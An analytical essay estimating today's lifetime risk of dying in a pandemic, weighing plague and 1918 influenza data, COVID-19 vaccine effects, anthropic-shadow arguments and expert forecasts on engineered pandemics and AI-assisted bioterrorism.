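Plague accounts for most of the long-run average, and it is also where the argument for lowering that average to estimate today's risk is strongest. Antibiotics cure most people with bubonic plague if treatment begins early. If antibiotics had prevented nine in ten of the deaths in the Plague of Justinian, the Black Death and the third plague pandemic, the lifetime risk calculated from Cirillo and Taleb's list would fall from 2.3 percent to about 0.6 percent.

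In London, the share of crisis deaths fell from 18 to 1.8 percent after 1665, nearly three centuries before doctors had antibiotics. Historians still debate why plague left the city. Cummins and colleagues doubt that it vanished suddenly, because deaths kept peaking in late autumn, as they had in the plague era, until the early 1700s in the richer parishes and the late 1720s in the poorer ones.

Antibiotics have reduced the risk from plague, but existing drugs may not work against a new disease. HIV spread after antibiotics were available, and it caused most of the pandemic deaths recorded since 1946. Modern medicine has probably lowered the average risk, but the record since 1946 is too short and too dependent on one disease to show by how much.

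Murray and colleagues estimated how many people a virus like the 1918 influenza would have killed in 2004 by applying the relationship between income and excess deaths in 1918–1920 to 2004 incomes. Their estimate was about 62 million, with a range of 51 to 81 million, and 96 percent of the deaths would have been in developing countries. That is about 1 percent of the world's population in 2004, roughly half the 1.6 to 2.5 percent that probably died in 1918. Applying the same reduction to the sum of recorded deaths since 1900 lowers the lifetime risk from 2.1 to 1.4 percent.

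The projection could be too high, because its data all come from before doctors could treat the bacterial pneumonia that often followed influenza. Associated Press' *Flu pandemic could kill 81 million, study says* (2006) points out that antibiotics and antiviral drugs should help greatly but remain out of reach in many poor countries, where Murray and colleagues expect nearly all the deaths.

Others thought the estimate was too low, at least for rich countries. In an editorial summarised by CIDRAP News, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson called the predicted threefold fall in mortality in the developed world "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". He added that nobody knew how an influenza pandemic would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV. Michael Osterholm, who directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, predicted that "we'll be lucky to have 1918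 medical care" in a severe pandemic, because it would interrupt the supply of drugs, about 80 percent of which came from abroad, and overwhelm hospitals that had almost no spare capacity.

COVID-19 gives some support to the sceptics. Murray and colleagues projected that a virus as dangerous as the 1918 one would kill 297,000 Americans, but COVID-19 killed more than three times that many. The comparison is imperfect because COVID-19 killed mainly old people, and the United States has many more of them than it had in 1918. Still, it suggests that the income relationship doesn't extend reliably to countries far richer than any in the 1918 data. Halving the 1918 rate is a reasonable adjustment for the world, but the projection's near-immunity for rich countries is less credible.

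Vaccines are the clearest case of medicine reducing the toll of a new disease. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to reported deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. The run without vaccines had 14.4 million more deaths in one year. The World Health Organization estimates 22 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, which suggests that vaccines prevented around two-fifths of the deaths the pandemic would otherwise have caused. The true share could be higher, because the model was fitted to official counts, which miss many deaths.

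Regional estimates show how uncertain such models are. In 33 countries of the European region, vaccination prevented an estimated 469,000 deaths among people over 60 by November 2021, about half of those expected without it. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 130,000 to 734,000. For Latin America and the Caribbean, *Estimated Deaths Averted in Adults by COVID-19 Vaccination* gives a range of 610,000 to 2.6 million deaths prevented. The share of expected deaths that vaccination prevented in the European countries ranged from 6 to 93 percent, and was largest in countries that vaccinated early.

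The first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials took place in December 2020, about a year after the outbreak began. Even a vaccine developed that unusually fast would have missed the deadliest wave of the 1918 influenza, which was over within months. Vaccines should therefore reduce the estimated risk more for slow pandemics, or ones with several waves, than for a fast influenza.

### Reasons the rate may be rising

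Medicine mainly lowers the share of people each pandemic kills, while most arguments that risk is rising are about how often pandemics happen. If pandemics became three times as frequent and a third as deadly, the lifetime risk would stay the same.

Many researchers expect more frequent pandemics because people are clearing forests, farming more animals and coming into closer contact with wildlife, which gives animal viruses more chances to infect humans. Marani and colleagues' scenario of tripled emergence follows this reasoning. But part of the recorded increase in new diseases comes from better detection, since laboratories can now identify small outbreaks that would have gone unnoticed in 1940. More outbreaks also do not mean proportionally more deaths, because most stay small.

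Estimates of a high current toll often depend on old events as well. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) criticises a widely cited average of 3.3 million deaths a year from diseases that jump from animals to people. That average would imply a lifetime risk of 2.9 percent, but it starts in 1918, and that year's pandemic raises it almost tenfold. Without 1918, the lifetime risk would be about 0.3 percent. Neither percentage is a good guide to today's risk, because a repeat of 1918 is possible but would probably be less deadly.

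Travel has changed the speed of pandemics more clearly than their number. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease doctor at Johns Hopkins, told Axios (*The new age of global pandemic risk*, 2020) that viruses now travel at the speed of a jet instead of a steamship, and that very large, dense cities make it easier for diseases to spread. Faster spread leaves less time to prepare hospitals and make vaccines. It would make less difference to the final death toll of a disease that was going to reach every country anyway, as influenza did by steamship in 1918.

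Travel may even make some diseases less deadly. Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* describes research, mostly from Oxford, in which frequent travel makes deadly outbreaks less severe by exposing communities to mild strains of a disease more often. The epidemics in the Americas after 1492 are an extreme example of what can happen without earlier exposure, since millions of people were exposed to several diseases for the first time. But this protection requires a mild relative of the new disease to be circulating already, so people can't rely on it against an unfamiliar virus.

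Better medicine lowers the risk of dying in a pandemic, while more frequent emergence of new diseases raises it. The evidence for medicine's effect is stronger, because researchers have roughly measured the lives saved by vaccines, whereas the effect of deforestation or air travel on pandemic deaths is still mostly inferred. For natural pandemics, an estimate of today's risk modestly below the long-run average is therefore easier to defend than one above it.

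### Catastrophes missing from the record

That conclusion covers pandemics of the sizes history has recorded, and larger ones are harder to judge. Some analysts of biological catastrophes have reasoned that the most extreme natural pandemics must be rare, because history contains almost none, and that they therefore deserve less attention than artificial ones. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, objects that this reasoning leaves out two sources of uncertainty. The historical record is a biased sample of past events, and the underlying causes of pandemics change over time. Manheim concludes that the probability of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the record suggests, not that it is high.

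The historical record is too short to rule out a much higher risk. No pandemic in the 2,449 years covered by Cirillo and Taleb's list killed two-thirds of humanity. But if such pandemics struck at random once every 800 years on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. Someone who lives 70 years would then have roughly an 8 percent chance of experiencing one and a 5 to 6 percent chance of dying in it. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, but it is more than twice the 2.3 percent calculated from recorded deaths.

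Manheim's point that the causes of pandemics change weakens this limit further. If only the 80 years since 1946 resemble the present, the same test could not rule out a pandemic of that size every 27 years. Nobody believes the rate is that high, because few diseases could kill so many people before the epidemic slowed down, but that reason comes from biology rather than the historical record.

Historical records may also be biased because only survivors keep them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the frequency of events that could end humanity. Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a given period and that humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive in 50 of those. People would also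 be alive in the 500 worlds without an eruption. Of the 550 worlds with people, 50, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their records. The true chance of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high.

In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance that humanity survives it, the record understates the event by a factor of:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

This factor is at most 1/Q. For the pandemics on historical lists, Q is very close to 1, because a disease that kills a few percent of people, or even a third, leaves many survivors to record it. Even if the Black Death had carried a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, the record would understate such plagues by at most about 1 percent, which is much less than the uncertainty in the Black Death's death toll.

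Survivorship does matter on a smaller scale. An epidemic that destroyed a community without writing, or killed the only people recording it, may have left no account. This is an ordinary gap in the evidence, like the lack of records for epidemics in Africa and the Americas.

Philosophers also dispute whether the bias exists for events that could kill everybody. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to observe a lower frequency of such events than the true one, but argues that humanity's long survival is itself evidence that they are rare. On this view, the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency remains a fair guide.

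Thomas argues by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history. The Martian would exist whether or not humanity had died out, so the supposed bias cannot affect its estimate. A human with the same records has essentially the same evidence and should reach the same conclusion. Thomas admits that one step is controversial, because some philosophers think a person's own existence is evidence about how many people there are. The dispute makes no difference for pandemics that kill a few percent of people, since both sides would use the recorded frequency.

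*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used the time humanity has already survived to estimate the highest plausible risk of extinction from natural causes. Thomas explains that 200,000 years of survival favours an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year over a rate of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of a million. Even the higher rate would add only 0.5 percentage points to a person's risk over a 70-year lifetime. But for most of those 200,000 years people lived in small, scattered groups, and a pandemic would have struggled to spread between them. The upper bound is therefore weaker evidence for disease than for asteroids or volcanoes, as Manheim's argument about changing conditions would suggest.

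### Engineered pandemics

Pandemics that people cause, by accident or deliberately, have no useful historical base rate, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that estimates of unprecedented risks have to rely mainly on experts' subjective judgement. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolated from a study of American laboratories to estimate a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance each year of a pandemic from an accident or misuse. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.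 Most participants expected AI to do so after 2030, but a model already had by April 2025. The experts also thought that safeguards could bring the risk back close to its starting level. These forecasts don't include a death toll, so they can't be converted directly into a lifetime risk. In the main scenario of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which adds only about 0.01 percentage points to lifetime risk. Larger attacks could add far more risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecaster with a strong record gave a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.01 percent chance that one would cause extinction.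 The median biorisk expert gave 3 percent and 1 percent. For somebody who would otherwise live until 2100, the forecasters' figures imply at least a 0.1 percent risk of death and the experts' figures at least 1.2 percent. Historical records can't show which group is closer.
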